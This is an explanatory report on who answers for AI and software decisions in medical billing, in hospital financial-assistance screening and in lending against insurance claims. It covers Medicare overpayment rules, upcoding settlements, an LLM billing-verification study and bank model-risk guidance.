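The federal regulation in eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* generally requires a clinic to report and return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, even if the overpayment resulted from an innocent error. The duty covers overpayments that the clinic identifies within six years of receiving the money. If the clinic keeps the money past the deadline, the debt becomes an "obligation" under the False Claims Act, and the clinic can face liability even if it sent the original claim in good faith.

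The rule changed on January 1, 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act Implications of CMS Final Medicare Overpayment Rule* (2024), the 60-day period previously started when a provider should have found the overpayment through reasonable diligence. It now starts when the provider "knowingly" receives or keeps the money, as the False Claims Act defines that term. Holtzman Vogel's *CMS's Revised Medicare Overpayment Rule* says this removes the concern that ordinary negligence alone could trigger the duty. But if a provider recklessly disregards an overpayment, the 60 days start on the date it did so, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *New Year Brings Material Changes to Medicare Overpayment Rule*.

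Software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of claims, and the overpayment rule allows time to look for the other affected claims. Morgan Lewis' *Tick Tock CMS Overpayment Refund Final Rule and Practical Implications* (2024) reports CMS's example of a physician whose record doesn't support the code on one claim. Suppose the infusion clinic finds that its note software recorded a wrong stop time and Medicare paid for an extra hour. If the clinic promptly investigates in good faith whether the same fault affected other claims, the rule suspends the refund deadline for up to 180 days.

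The clinic should also consider which payment errors its software flags. Lodhiya and McManus count only payments that fall short of the contract rate, because their customers want to recover money. But comparing expected and actual payments can also reveal overpayments. A manager who hides overpaid Medicare claims from her staff would have trouble arguing later that the clinic didn't know about them.

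### Employee, clinic and contractor

An employee can be personally liable under the False Claims Act, which applies to "any person". But the government usually pursues the organization, because it received the money and can repay it. A biller who made an honest mistake is more likely to face retraining or dismissal than a federal lawsuit. A biller who knowingly submits false claims also risks being barred from working for providers that bill federal programs.

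Employees can also bring the case themselves. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually 15% to 30%, and prohibits employers from retaliating. In March 2026, the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over inaccurate diagnosis codes, partly because of a suit by its former coding auditor, according to National Law Review's *False Claims Act Roundup Series* (2026).

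The clinic generally answers for what its staff do in their jobs. It also chose the software, set the daily targets and received the payment, so the duty to return an overpayment falls mainly on the clinic.

Hiring a billing company doesn't remove that responsibility, because the claims still go out in the clinic's name. The billing company can also be liable if it knowingly submits false claims or causes the clinic to submit them. A contract may decide which one reimburses the other, but it doesn't prevent the government from suing either. A fee based on a percentage of collections gives the billing company a reason to prefer higher-paying codes, so the clinic should have someone else audit a sample of the claims.

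Contractors' owners can also have to pay. Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits* describes a $56.5 million settlement with two companies that assess patients' health, in which one company's founder also agreed to pay. Whistleblowers had accused them of submitting false diagnosis information to private Medicare insurers.

### A settlement over suggested diagnoses

Many recent cases concern Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private plans more for sicker patients. Some plans pass a percentage of that money to the medical groups that treat the patients. An added diagnosis can therefore raise a group's income even if the patient receives no extra care.

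The Villages Health System, a medical group in a Florida retirement community, reached a $541.5 million settlement in August 2026 over diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024. According to Mondaq's *The Villages Health System Settles Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Allegations For $541.5 Million* (2026), employees searched for additional diagnoses after patients' visits, sometimes more than a year later, and proposed them to clinicians. In "sprints", employees targeted particular diagnoses and the clinicians who had already shown they were willing to add them. The group changed a record only after a clinician accepted the proposal.

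That approval was a poor safeguard. The group's own coders reviewed certain high-risk diagnoses from 2023 and found that about 54% lacked support. An outside consultant found that 23% of a separate sample lacked support. Some amendments came from a clinician who had not treated the patient, according to National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*.

The accounts of the case describe proposals from employees, not AI. But coding software can make the same kind of suggestion much faster, and a clinician can accept it just as easily. According to National Law Review's roundup, the federal health department's inspector general says it is increasing its oversight of AI risks in diagnosis coding, including the questions that software prompts staff to send to physicians. CMS has also decided that, from 2027, diagnoses without a link to a face-to-face visit will not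 count toward a plan's payments, which should reduce the profit from searching old records.

The Villages group reported itself in December 2024, and the settlement is 1.5 times the estimated $361 million the group received for unsupported diagnoses. How much the government recovers from the group will depend on its bankruptcy. WUSF's *The Villages Health's $541 million settlement highlights the cost of 'upcoding'* (2026) reports that three Medicare Advantage insurers were responsible for part of the settlement. Mondaq's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny Of Medicare Advantage Providers* says that one of two other recent settlements with providers also gave credit for self-disclosure.

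Two smaller settlements show that responsibility for a code can extend beyond submitting it. In August 2026, Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million over allegations of "causing the submission" of false codes, according to the Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Monogram Health Agrees to Pay $2.4M* (2026). In October, the AIDS Healthcare Foundation agreed to pay $1.44 million over allegations that included "failing to delete" invalid codes, according to the Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026). Staff who discover a wrong diagnosis after submitting it therefore still need to have it deleted.

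### Do AI-written notes raise bills?

Software that drafts the clinical note can affect the bill before a coder sees it. Physicians bill most office visits at one of several levels, and a higher level pays more. Since 2021, the level has depended on the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time spent, so a longer note alone doesn't justify a higher level.

AI note-taking can still raise the billing level in two ways. It may record work that the physician did but used to leave out of the notes, such as changing the dose of a second drug. It may also turn a passing remark about an old back problem into a condition that the physician supposedly treated. Both raise the average bill, so the increase alone can't show whether the clinic is overbilling now or was underbilling before.

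Suppose billed levels rise in 20 of 100 visits after a clinic installs the software. If a review finds that 15 of the increases reflect work that earlier notes would have missed and five are unsupported, the software has mostly corrected underbilling, but the clinic would still have to correct the other five claims. Reviewers should compare the notes with recordings of the visits, without knowing which notes AI drafted, and should also look for codes that are too low.

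The Villages group shows why the argument about underbilling needs this kind of evidence. Outside consultants told it in 2016 and 2019 that it was "undercoding". Even if they were right at the time, the group later added many diagnoses that its patients' records didn't support.

### Software that declines to approve a code

Coding software can save time without making the codes more accurate. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) cites a Scandinavian randomized trial in which a coding tool cut the median time for longer texts by 46% but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Language models have also performed poorly on complicated payment rules. *NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Pitkäranta, August 2025) reported that the best model correctly sorted only seven of 13 hospital cases into payment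 groups. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software can already apply such rules exactly.

Hölter and colleagues therefore divide the work between ordinary software and a language model. The software checks fixed rules, such as whether a code exists on the treatment date, whether the quantity is within the limit, and whether two codes exclude each other. The model then assesses whether the note supports each billed item, contradicts it or lacks required information. For a verdict of support or contradiction, the model must quote the relevant words from the note. The software discards the verdict if it can't find the quotation there.

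The system approves a case only if every item passes both parts. If the note records an infusion but not its duration, the system should report insufficient documentation. If the model gives no valid quotation, the system does not approve the case and records why.

The researchers tested four fairly small models on 36 invented cases based on the structure of the German fee schedule for physicians. They compared the design with giving the same model all the rules and asking it to do everything at once. A false acceptance means the system approved a case it should not have.

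| Model | Correct, divided design | False acceptances, divided design | Correct, single request | False acceptances, single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 of 36 | 0 | 35 of 36 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 of 36 | 5 | 19 of 36 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 of 36 | 0 | 32 of 36 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 of 36 | 1 | 32 of 36 | 0 |

Across the four models, the divided design got slightly fewer of the 144 cases right, 111 compared with 118, but it wrongly approved only six, compared with 16. Most of the drop in wrong approvals came from one weak model, so it may not carry over to better ones.

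The quotation rule creates extra work for staff. Across two versions of the design, it blocked 21 verdicts, 19 of which were correct. For a biller, wrongly holding a valid claim usually causes a delay, while wrongly approving an unsupported one can lead to repaying the money or worse. A clinic might accept quite a few unnecessary checks to avoid one false claim, if it has enough staff to do them.

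Every model did better when the researchers took the simpler step of listing exactly what the note had to contain for each code. With the list, the four models together recognized missing information in 44 of 56 attempts, compared with 29 without it. An infusion clinic could give its human coders the same kind of list.

The test used short notes that an AI model drafted and two of the researchers edited. No billing staff took part. The quotation rule is easy to satisfy because a single matching letter counts. A quotation also can't reveal an error in the note itself, such as a wrong stop time.

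## Who decides which patients get free care, a payment plan or a collection notice?

The hospital's billing office decides how to handle the balance a patient owes after insurance. Many hospitals now use a vendor's software to help decide whether to reduce the balance under their financial assistance policies or try to collect it. Federal tax rules let a nonprofit hospital rely on such software to give a patient help, but not to conclude that the patient doesn't qualify.

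### Ability to pay and likelihood of paying

Undue Medical Debt's *Predictive Analytics in the Age of Un(der)insurance* distinguishes two scores that vendors sell. An ability-to-pay score estimates a patient's income and household size to assess whether she could afford the bill. A propensity-to-pay score estimates how likely she is to pay it and also uses her record of paying earlier bills. Undue is a charity that pays off medical debts and wants hospitals to give more patients assistance. Its paper relies on interviews with hospital staff, vendors and patient advocates, not on measurements of its own.

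The most accurate ability-to-pay tools check actual income, for example in state tax returns, but this costs more and requires the patient's permission. Many tools instead estimate income from credit records, spending and sometimes neighborhood data. Some infer household size from how many people receive mail at the address.

The hospital then compares the estimated income with the federal poverty level, which rises with household size. Each hospital generally sets its own income limit for free care. *The impact of inconsistent financial assistance at hospitals*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that these limits range from below 100% of the poverty level to 600%. The most common is 200%, or about $50,000 for a family of three. The same family could therefore get free care at one hospital and a bill at another nearby, even if both estimated its income correctly.

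The Lown Institute's *Can AI help reduce medical debt?* gives examples of what hospitals and vendors do with the scores.

| Organization | What the software estimates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Grady Health, Georgia | Income relative to the poverty level, at registration | A patient at 0% to 400% automatically gets the discount for her level |
| A health system in Indiana | The chance of collecting at least $50 within 12 months | The hospital's policy doesn't explain every use of the score |
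| Waystar, a vendor | When and how much a patient can be expected to pay | The software sets how often, and through which channels, the hospital contacts her |

A patient who owes $4,000 and sends $50 would count as a success under the Indiana score, so a high score doesn't mean that she can afford the bill or will finish paying it.

### Why a reliable payer may qualify for free care

In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Christopher Goodman, a physician at the University of South Carolina, and Kelsey Chalmers, a research director at the Lown Institute, illustrate this problem with a hypothetical patient. She is a single mother who earns $35,000 a year and has a short hospital stay during a mental health crisis. She would probably qualify for free care at most nonprofit hospitals, but she doesn't apply. If the hospital uses software to identify eligible patients, it will find her and can tell her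 that she owes nothing. If it uses software to predict who will pay, her good credit score and paid hospital bills will make her look like a likely payer, and the hospital may pursue her for the money.

Suppose the hospital also treats a man who earns $150,000 and ignored his last two bills. A propensity-to-pay score might put the mother's chance of paying at 90% and the man's at 20%. If the hospital used this score to decide who needs help, it would charge the mother and forgive the man's bill.

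Researchers and hospital managers sometimes treat whether a patient will pay and whether the patient can afford to pay as the same question. In *Predicting a Need for Financial Assistance in Emergency Department Care*, Davis, Nourazari and colleagues (2021) used the accounts of 1,055,941 patients at 27 emergency departments. Despite the title, their models predicted whether a patient would pay the balance within 90 days. One model correctly identified 87% of failures to pay, but some people who don't pay could afford to. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, likewise presents propensity-to-pay tools as a way to estimate what patients can afford.

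Hospitals have a practical reason to combine the scores. Some of the people interviewed for Undue said that a propensity-to-pay score helps them exclude higher-income patients whom the income estimate wrongly marks as poor. But it would also exclude the single mother. Undue suggests checking large awards and a sample of the others instead. It also suggests that hospitals screen patients for assistance first, and use the propensity-to-pay score only to plan collection from those who can afford their bills. This would cost hospitals some revenue, because some poor patients pay when billed.

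Goodman and Chalmers' article, which the Lown Institute describes as a viewpoint, shows how a hospital could misuse these tools, but not how many hospitals do. In an accompanying editorial, Maanasa Kona of Georgetown University recommends requiring hospitals to design their tools so that everyone eligible gets assistance, and to attest that the tools comply with the law. She also discusses how states could shift the work of obtaining assistance from patients to hospitals, according to *Making Financial Assistance Programs Equitable and Accessible*, a summary by her research center, the Center on Health Insurance Reforms.

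In a national survey of 1,488 American adults in late 2021, only 21.6% were fairly or very comfortable with software that predicts whether patients will pay their bills, compared with 55.8% for software that diagnoses a stroke in an emergency. People who had experienced discrimination in health care were less comfortable with administrative predictions than other people were. Hospitals have greatly expanded their use of AI in billing since then, so opinions may have changed.

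### What a nonprofit hospital must do before severe collection

Section 501(r) of the federal tax code requires nonprofit hospitals, as a condition of tax exemption, to have a written financial assistance policy for emergency and other medically necessary care, and to publicize who qualifies and how to apply. The federal rules don't say how poor a patient must be to qualify. According to the Center on Health Insurance Reforms, 19 states and the District of Columbia had set their own standards for hospitals' assistance programs as of 2023. Section 501(r) doesn't cover for-profit hospitals or independent infusion clinics.

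The most detailed rules concern "extraordinary collection actions". These include suing a patient, garnishing her wages, reporting her debt to a credit bureau, delaying or refusing necessary care because of an old unpaid bill and, in most cases, selling the debt. Before taking one, a hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the patient qualifies for assistance. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization, reports that 59% of hospitals' policies allow at least one such action and only 4% rule them all out, while the rest don't specify.

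One way to make reasonable efforts is to notify the patient and wait. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the hospital generally can't begin severe collection until 120 days after it sends the first bill following the patient's discharge. At least 30 days before it begins, it must send her a written notice describing the available help and the steps it plans to take, and try to tell her in conversation too. She normally has 240 days from the first bill to apply for help.

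In the regulation's example, a hospital sends the first bill on March 3 and the warning on June 1. It may report the debt to credit bureaus from July 2, but the patient can still apply until October 29. If she qualifies, the hospital must refund what she overpaid and take reasonable steps to have the report removed.

The other way is to find the patient eligible without an application, which the rules call presumptive eligibility. The hospital might rely on a vendor's income estimate or her enrollment in a public program for low-income people. If it gives her the most generous help in its policy, it has made reasonable efforts. If it gives her a 50% discount when free care was possible, it must also explain the basis for the discount and give her time to apply for more.

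A hospital can't rule a patient out the same way. The IRS, the federal tax agency, says a presumptive finding of ineligibility doesn't count as reasonable efforts. The hospital may use outside data to predict who is unlikely to qualify, but it must still notify those patients, wait, and process any application. Even a signed statement that a patient doesn't want to apply isn't enough.

This protection depends heavily on the patient applying. If she never does, the hospital can begin severe collection measures once it has given notice and waited. Undue cites an estimate by Dollar For, a group that helps patients apply, that just under 30% of people who qualify for assistance receive it. The waiting period also doesn't apply to milder measures, so a hospital could use a propensity-to-pay score to decide whom to call or put on a payment plan soon after the visit.

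### Using a score only to give help

Income estimates can be too high or too low. A patient advocate told Undue that software had treated several families in one apartment as a single household and added up their incomes, so poor patients lost assistance. In Oregon, some well-off people whose relatives supported them appeared poor because they had no job or credit history. Credit records also contain little information about people without bank accounts, who make up 23% of those earning less than $25,000 a year.

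The harm from such errors depends on what the hospital does with the score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients with unpaid bills qualify for free care, and the software finds 240 of them. If the hospital uses the score only to grant free care, those 240 avoid the paperwork, and the other 60 still get the usual notices and a chance to apply. If staff assume that everyone the software didn't identify can pay, and stop telling them about assistance, the 60 are worse off than they would be without the software.

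If a hospital grants assistance by mistake, it loses the payment on a bill, but a mistaken refusal can cost a patient part of her wages or lead her to put off further treatment. The hospital can therefore automate approvals with software and audit a sample of them. A staff member should make any decision to refuse assistance or begin severe collection, based on the patient's actual income and household size instead of the score.

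The timing of screening also matters. Of four health systems Undue describes, three screened at least some uninsured patients at the start. None routinely screened insured patients that early, and two waited until a bill had gone unpaid for 120 days. Managers explained that many insured patients will pay something if billed. Eva Stahl, an Undue vice president, told HFMA that more hospitals are considering earlier screening, but nobody fully knows how common it is.

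### Who answers for a vendor's score

The hospital is responsible for how it uses the score. According to the IRS's *Financial assistance policies (FAPs)*, the hospital's assistance policy or separate billing policy must name the office or committee with final authority to decide that the hospital has made reasonable efforts and may begin severe collection actions. The governing board, or a body it authorizes, must adopt the assistance policy.

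A hospital keeps this responsibility when it hires a collection agency. If the agency sues a patient too early, the tax rules treat the hospital as having done so. The IRS may excuse the error if it wasn't egregious and the hospital supervised the agency in good faith, corrected the error and disclosed it.

A hospital also can't refuse assistance based on information it has reason to believe is wrong. In one of the regulation's examples, a debt collector's employee approaches a patient as she leaves the hospital and asks for her family's income. She says she would need to check her tax returns, but he accepts a "rough estimate" and marks her ineligible. The hospital has broken the rule because the employee had reason to think the figure was unreliable. If a hospital kept hearing that its software counted roommates as family, it would have similar trouble defending a refusal based on the software's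 estimate.

It can still be unclear who is responsible within the hospital. One revenue-cycle leader told Undue that the counselors who process applications probably didn't know the hospital ran automated screens. Responsibility was clearer at another hospital, where a community health leader managed the assistance policy, the chief financial officer signed off on it and the board approved it. The community health leader would also be a sensible person to control the software's settings. Whoever decides whether the assistance screen runs before or after the propensity-to-pay score affects more patients than any single counselor does.

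### What a patient can contest

A patient has the most power once she submits a complete application. The hospital must then suspend severe collection actions, decide whether she qualifies, and tell her in writing what it decided and why. She can correct a wrong income with a tax return or explain that her roommates aren't family. The counselor needs the authority to replace the vendor's estimate with the corrected information.

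She can't contest a propensity-to-pay score the same way. Section 501(r) doesn't require the hospital to show it to her, and she may not know it exists. The hospital must disclose what outside information it uses to find eligible patients, but Undue says most of these disclosures are extremely generic. The Lown Institute's *Hospital financial assistance policies have changed, but not always for the better* lists new mentions of outside vendors as a common change to hospitals' policies between 2021 and 2023. Goodman says he used to be able to ask someone at the hospital about a patient's application, but clear answers are harder to get now that hospitals use outside companies.

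Some states give patients more protection, according to Undue's summary of their laws:

- Since July 2024, Oregon has required nonprofit hospitals to screen patients who are uninsured, on Medicaid or owe more than $500 before billing them. It bans propensity-to-pay tools from the screening and forbids collection while a patient appeals.
- From July 2027, California will require hospitals to notify patients of the result in writing and let them appeal it. Hospitals may use a vendor's software but must document their screening methods.
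- Minnesota forbids hospitals to start a payment plan, offer a loan or refer a bill to collections while they are deciding whether a patient qualifies. Otherwise, she might agree to two years of instalments for care that should have been free.

Some evidence suggests that stronger assistance rules reduce debt. *Financial Assistance Policy, Hospital Charity Care, and Medical Debt in Collections* (Santos, Lindrooth and colleagues, 2026) covers 582 hospitals and 689 counties. In the three years after Oregon introduced a financial assistance policy, the share of people with medical debt in collections fell more there than in comparison states, and hospitals' spending on charity care rose more. But the study appeared in January 2026, only 18 months after Oregon's screening requirement took effect, so its three years of results must concern an earlier policy and don't show whether automated screening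 works.

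## What does the credit officer answer for when lending to a clinic or hospital?

When a lender advances money against a clinic's unpaid claims, the credit officer answers for the size and terms of the loan. She sets them partly on the basis of a forecast of what insurers will pay. If that forecast is too high, the lender advances more than the claims can support, and the officer has to explain why she relied on the forecast.

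### When the forecast is too high

Suppose the infusion clinic has $1,000,000 of unpaid claims, valued at contract rates. The vendor's model forecasts that insurers will pay 92% of that amount. The borrowing base is then $920,000, and an 85% advance rate produces a loan of $782,000. But insurers end up paying only 80% of the $1,000,000.

| | At the forecast 92% | At the actual 80% |
|---|---|---|
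| Cash from the claims | $920,000 | $800,000 |
| Loan supported at an 85% advance rate | $782,000 | $680,000 |
| Cash left after repaying a $782,000 loan | $138,000 | $18,000 |

By its own formula, the lender has advanced $102,000 too much. The claims still bring in slightly more than the loan, so the lender hasn't lost that money. But most of its safety margin is gone, and the claims would not have covered the loan if insurers had paid less than 78.2%.

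Under a typical loan agreement, the clinic would have to repay the $102,000 excess promptly, just when it had $120,000 less cash than it expected. The officer can insist on payment, or she can let the clinic repay over several months and accept more risk in the meantime. Her choice depends on whether the clinic can survive paying at once, which a forecast of insurers' payments doesn't show.

### What the officer decides beyond the forecast

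The officer also decides which unpaid claims count toward the borrowing base. Lenders commonly exclude claims that have gone unpaid for longer than a set limit. According to ABF Journal, valid claims on government programs, especially Medicaid, often pass that limit before the program pays them. A hospital that gets 60% of its business from government programs will therefore have a smaller and less reliable borrowing base than one that gets 60% from commercial insurers, even if both are owed the same total.

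She can also set reserves, which are amounts the lender subtracts to cover particular risks. Suppose $100,000 of the clinic's claims are too old to count. The remaining $900,000, at a 92% forecast and an 85% advance rate, supports a loan of $703,800. If the officer subtracts a $30,000 reserve because Medicare may demand a repayment, the clinic can borrow $673,800. That is $108,200 less than in the first calculation, with no change in the forecast.

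The officer needs to know what the 92% already includes. Many lenders hold reserves for denials, but a good payment forecast already allows for denials. Subtracting them twice would leave the clinic with less cash without protecting the lender from any additional risk.

She can also act on doubts about the forecast by lowering the advance rate. At 74% instead of 85%, the original $920,000 borrowing base would have supported about $680,000, the amount the claims turned out to justify. But a lower advance rate doesn't record what she doubted. If she thinks 92% is too high for one drug, it is better to correct that figure and write down why, so that a colleague can check her reasoning later.

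The credit officer can use covenants, the promises a borrower makes in the loan agreement, to get information the model lacks. The clinic might promise to report its denials every month, to tell the lender about any audit within five days, and not to borrow elsewhere without permission. The officer answers for both requesting and reading those reports.

### What a payment history can miss

A payment history shows how insurers treated earlier claims, but it may not reveal that the clinic's largest insurer is now disputing a drug's price, or that the clinic's contract with that insurer ends next month.

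An audit can reduce the lender's cash even if the forecast is right about every claim. If Medicare decides it overpaid the clinic last year, it can generally deduct the debt from what it owes on new claims. If the model correctly predicts that Medicare will approve $200,000 of claims but the clinic owes $150,000, only $50,000 will arrive. ABF Journal warns that a provider with excellent collections may have a billing violation that could undo years of Medicare payments.

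A new Medicare program, the Ambulatory Specialty Model, will cause a similar problem for some specialists. It starts in January 2027 and is mandatory for selected doctors who treat heart failure or low back pain (McCulty, Franco and Rangel, 2026, *Upcoming ASM Payment Model Changes Impact Healthcare Lenders*). Medicare will compare each doctor's costs and quality with those of others treating the same condition, and will adjust payments two years later. The largest cut will be 9% at first and 12% by 2033.

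These adjustments follow doctors who change jobs. If a cardiology practice hires a doctor in 2029 who scored badly elsewhere in 2027, the practice's Medicare income could fall even if its own payment history is spotless. McCulty and colleagues advise lenders to track such liabilities and allow for them in the borrowing base. They also expect doctors who earn bonuses to ask lenders to count the bonuses.

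Some providers are moving to capitation, in which an insurer pays a fixed monthly amount per patient however much care the patient uses. These providers submit fewer claims, so they have less to borrow against. They also take on the risk that patients will need more care than the payments cover. A model that forecasts claims would reflect the drop in claims but not this added risk.

In February 2024, a cyberattack shut down Change Healthcare, one of the largest American clearinghouses, and for weeks many providers could not submit claims or receive payments normally. A model trained on earlier data would have predicted payment dates that had become impossible. Lenders' age limits on claims would also have been misleading, because many claims were late for a reason unrelated to whether insurers would eventually pay. An officer could reasonably have kept counting those claims toward a clinic's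 credit for longer than usual. Applying the age limit automatically would have cut the clinic's credit when it most needed cash.

### Overrides in either direction

An officer can override a model by lending less or more than it supports. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, gave banks detailed advice on such overrides in *Credit Scoring Models*. The advice covered scores for consumer and small business loans, not forecasts of insurers' payments, but its categories also suit the infusion clinic.

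The bulletin distinguished overrides by their reasons. In a policy override, the lender applies a standing rule, such as never lending to a clinic in its first year. In an informational override, the lender relies on a fact the model lacks, such as a dispute with an insurer. An intuitive override is based on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to count each kind separately and measure how the resulting loans performed.

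It also defined the high-side override rate as the share of applicants scoring above the cutoff whom the lender rejects, and the low-side rate as the share scoring below the cutoff whom it approves. If 120 clinics score above the cutoff and the lender rejects six, the high-side rate is 5%. If 80 score below it and the lender approves 12, the low-side rate is 15%.

Banks were supposed to cap these rates and phase out overrides that didn't work. Frequent overrides could mean that the model left out something important, or that officers were ignoring a good model. They could also hide discrimination. Under the bulletin, examiners were supposed to compare applicants whom officers approved despite low scores with applicants from protected groups whom the bank rejected at similar scores.

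Rejections are harder to evaluate than approvals. A lender can see whether the 12 low-scoring clinics it approved repaid, but not whether the six high-scoring ones it rejected would have. Changes to a borrowing base don't have this problem, because insurers will still pay or deny the claims. The lender could easily record how often each officer's changes, and each kind of reason for them, proved right.

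### The 2026 guidance on models

In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their main guidance to banks on using models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from models, including from decisions based on their output. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a booklet for OCC examiners.

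The new guidance contains no replacement for the bulletin's advice on overrides. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, lists override analysis among the subjects that the agencies no longer discuss in detail. A bank can still count its overrides and has good reason to do so.

SR 26-2 keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model and get the bank to fix what they find. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about change. At the infusion clinic's lender, the credit officer may know the clinic well but not understand how the model works. An analyst who understands the model may earn a bonus for every loan, and so lack independence. A junior reviewer with both knowledge and independence may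 find the error but lack the standing to get it fixed.

The guidance also warns that a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. The clinic's vendor may have built its forecasts to help billers choose which claims to check. A biller mainly needs the model to rank claims correctly by risk, but a lender needs accurate dollar amounts. If the model overestimates every claim's payment by 12 points, the biller's ranking is still correct, but the lender advances too much on every claim.

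In the 1997 bulletin's example of the same problem with borrowers, a bank might originally have had 60 good accounts for every bad one at a certain score, and later only 30. The score could still rank borrowers correctly, but the share of bad accounts would have risen from 1.6% to 3.2%. The bulletin also warned against using a model developed for business loans under $250,000 to judge applicants for $1 million loans.

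A bank that buys a model is still responsible for checking it. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, sound practice includes learning about the model's design and performance and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, even if the vendor withholds its code and data. The infusion clinic's lender could do much of this without seeing any code, by comparing past forecasts with what each insurer paid for each drug.

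SR 26-2 also calls for "well-defined accountability", with particular people responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model. It doesn't require the credit officer to be one of them. A bank could sensibly make one manager responsible for the forecast's accuracy and the officer responsible for how she used it on this loan. If she ignored the manager's warning that the forecast was unreliable for new drugs, most of the fault would be hers. The manager would bear more of the fault if nobody had tested the forecast.

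### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick, the earlier threshold was $1 billion. Smaller banks may still find it relevant if they rely heavily on complex models, but a community bank lending to one infusion clinic will usually be outside its main audience.

Examiners will not criticize even a large bank merely for departing from the guidance, because it sets no enforceable standards. Under a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing models badly. The regulator would therefore have to object to the lending itself, for example if the bank kept making large advances on forecasts it knew were wrong.

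SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic from its definition of a model, so it doesn't cover the spreadsheet that multiplies the borrowing base by 85%, though it does cover the statistical forecast behind it. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. A language model that the lender used to read the clinic's denial letters and propose a reserve would be outside the guidance, although the agencies say a bank's ordinary risk management should cover it.

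American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, supports the regulators' decision not to apply the old rules to AI agents but criticizes them for not replacing those rules. It asks whether a bank could name the individual, not the committee, who answers for each agent. If a lender uses one agent to read the denial letters, another to set the reserve and a third to release the advance, each may depend on the one before it, and a credit officer who sees only the final amount may not know which agent made a mistake.

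The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but there was no sign by early December 2026 that they had done so. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns examinations of banks' technology, not their lending models.

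### What examiners may ask about AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term in a recent executive order. Risk depends on what could happen if a system fails and how much the system can do without a person, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can send money may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

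Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) says the framework's examples put "real-time credit decisioning" in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second highest. At the infusion clinic's lender, a system that released advances by itself would probably belong in the highest tier, and one that proposed an amount for the officer to approve would probably belong in the second highest. Her approval would reduce the risk only if she had the time and authority to refuse. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says a high volume of approvals can undermine this kind of oversight.

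The framework also says that outsourcing an AI system doesn't generally shift the bank's accountability for its use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank may identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do and creates no new requirements.

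In October 2026, Reuters reported that the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks how they limit and track AI agents and whether people remain involved in key decisions (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The questions focused on cybersecurity, but a bank that can't identify who approves its agents' actions in that area may also have trouble identifying who approves an advance.

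State agencies matter more for smaller lenders. They supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own AI questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State examiners may also question nonbank financial companies, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*. A lender that says it uses no AI could still have to produce a list of its software and vendors, since a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

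Federal expectations about vendors may soon loosen. The agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 vendor guidance, which they say banks applied too broadly. Comments were due by November 16, 2026. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the new version would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. Like SR 26-2, the new guidance would not be enforceable in itself.

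### Merchant cash advances

Many companies that finance clinics are not banks, so SR 26-2 doesn't apply to them. Their credit officers answer mainly to their employer and to the investors or banks that fund it. These companies can lose money on a bad forecast, so they have some reason to test their forecasts. But those that charge enough can profit even if many borrowers fail.

The clearest example is the merchant cash advance, in which a funder pays a business a lump sum in exchange for a share of its future sales. Bloomberg Government's *Merchant Cash Advances Surface in Health-Care Bankruptcies* (2026) reports that these agreements escape the rules for ordinary loans, so funders can charge more. An investment banker told the outlet that the rates funders demand make them willing to bet on a provider that may go bankrupt. Some funders offer providers that depend on Medicaid better terms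 than other lenders do, because they see the government as a reliable payer.

A hypothetical advance shows how expensive this can be. If a clinic receives $100,000 and pays back $5,000 a week for 26 weeks, it pays $30,000 more than it received. The equivalent annual interest rate is about 107%, rather than 30%, because the clinic starts returning the money within weeks and finishes in half a year.

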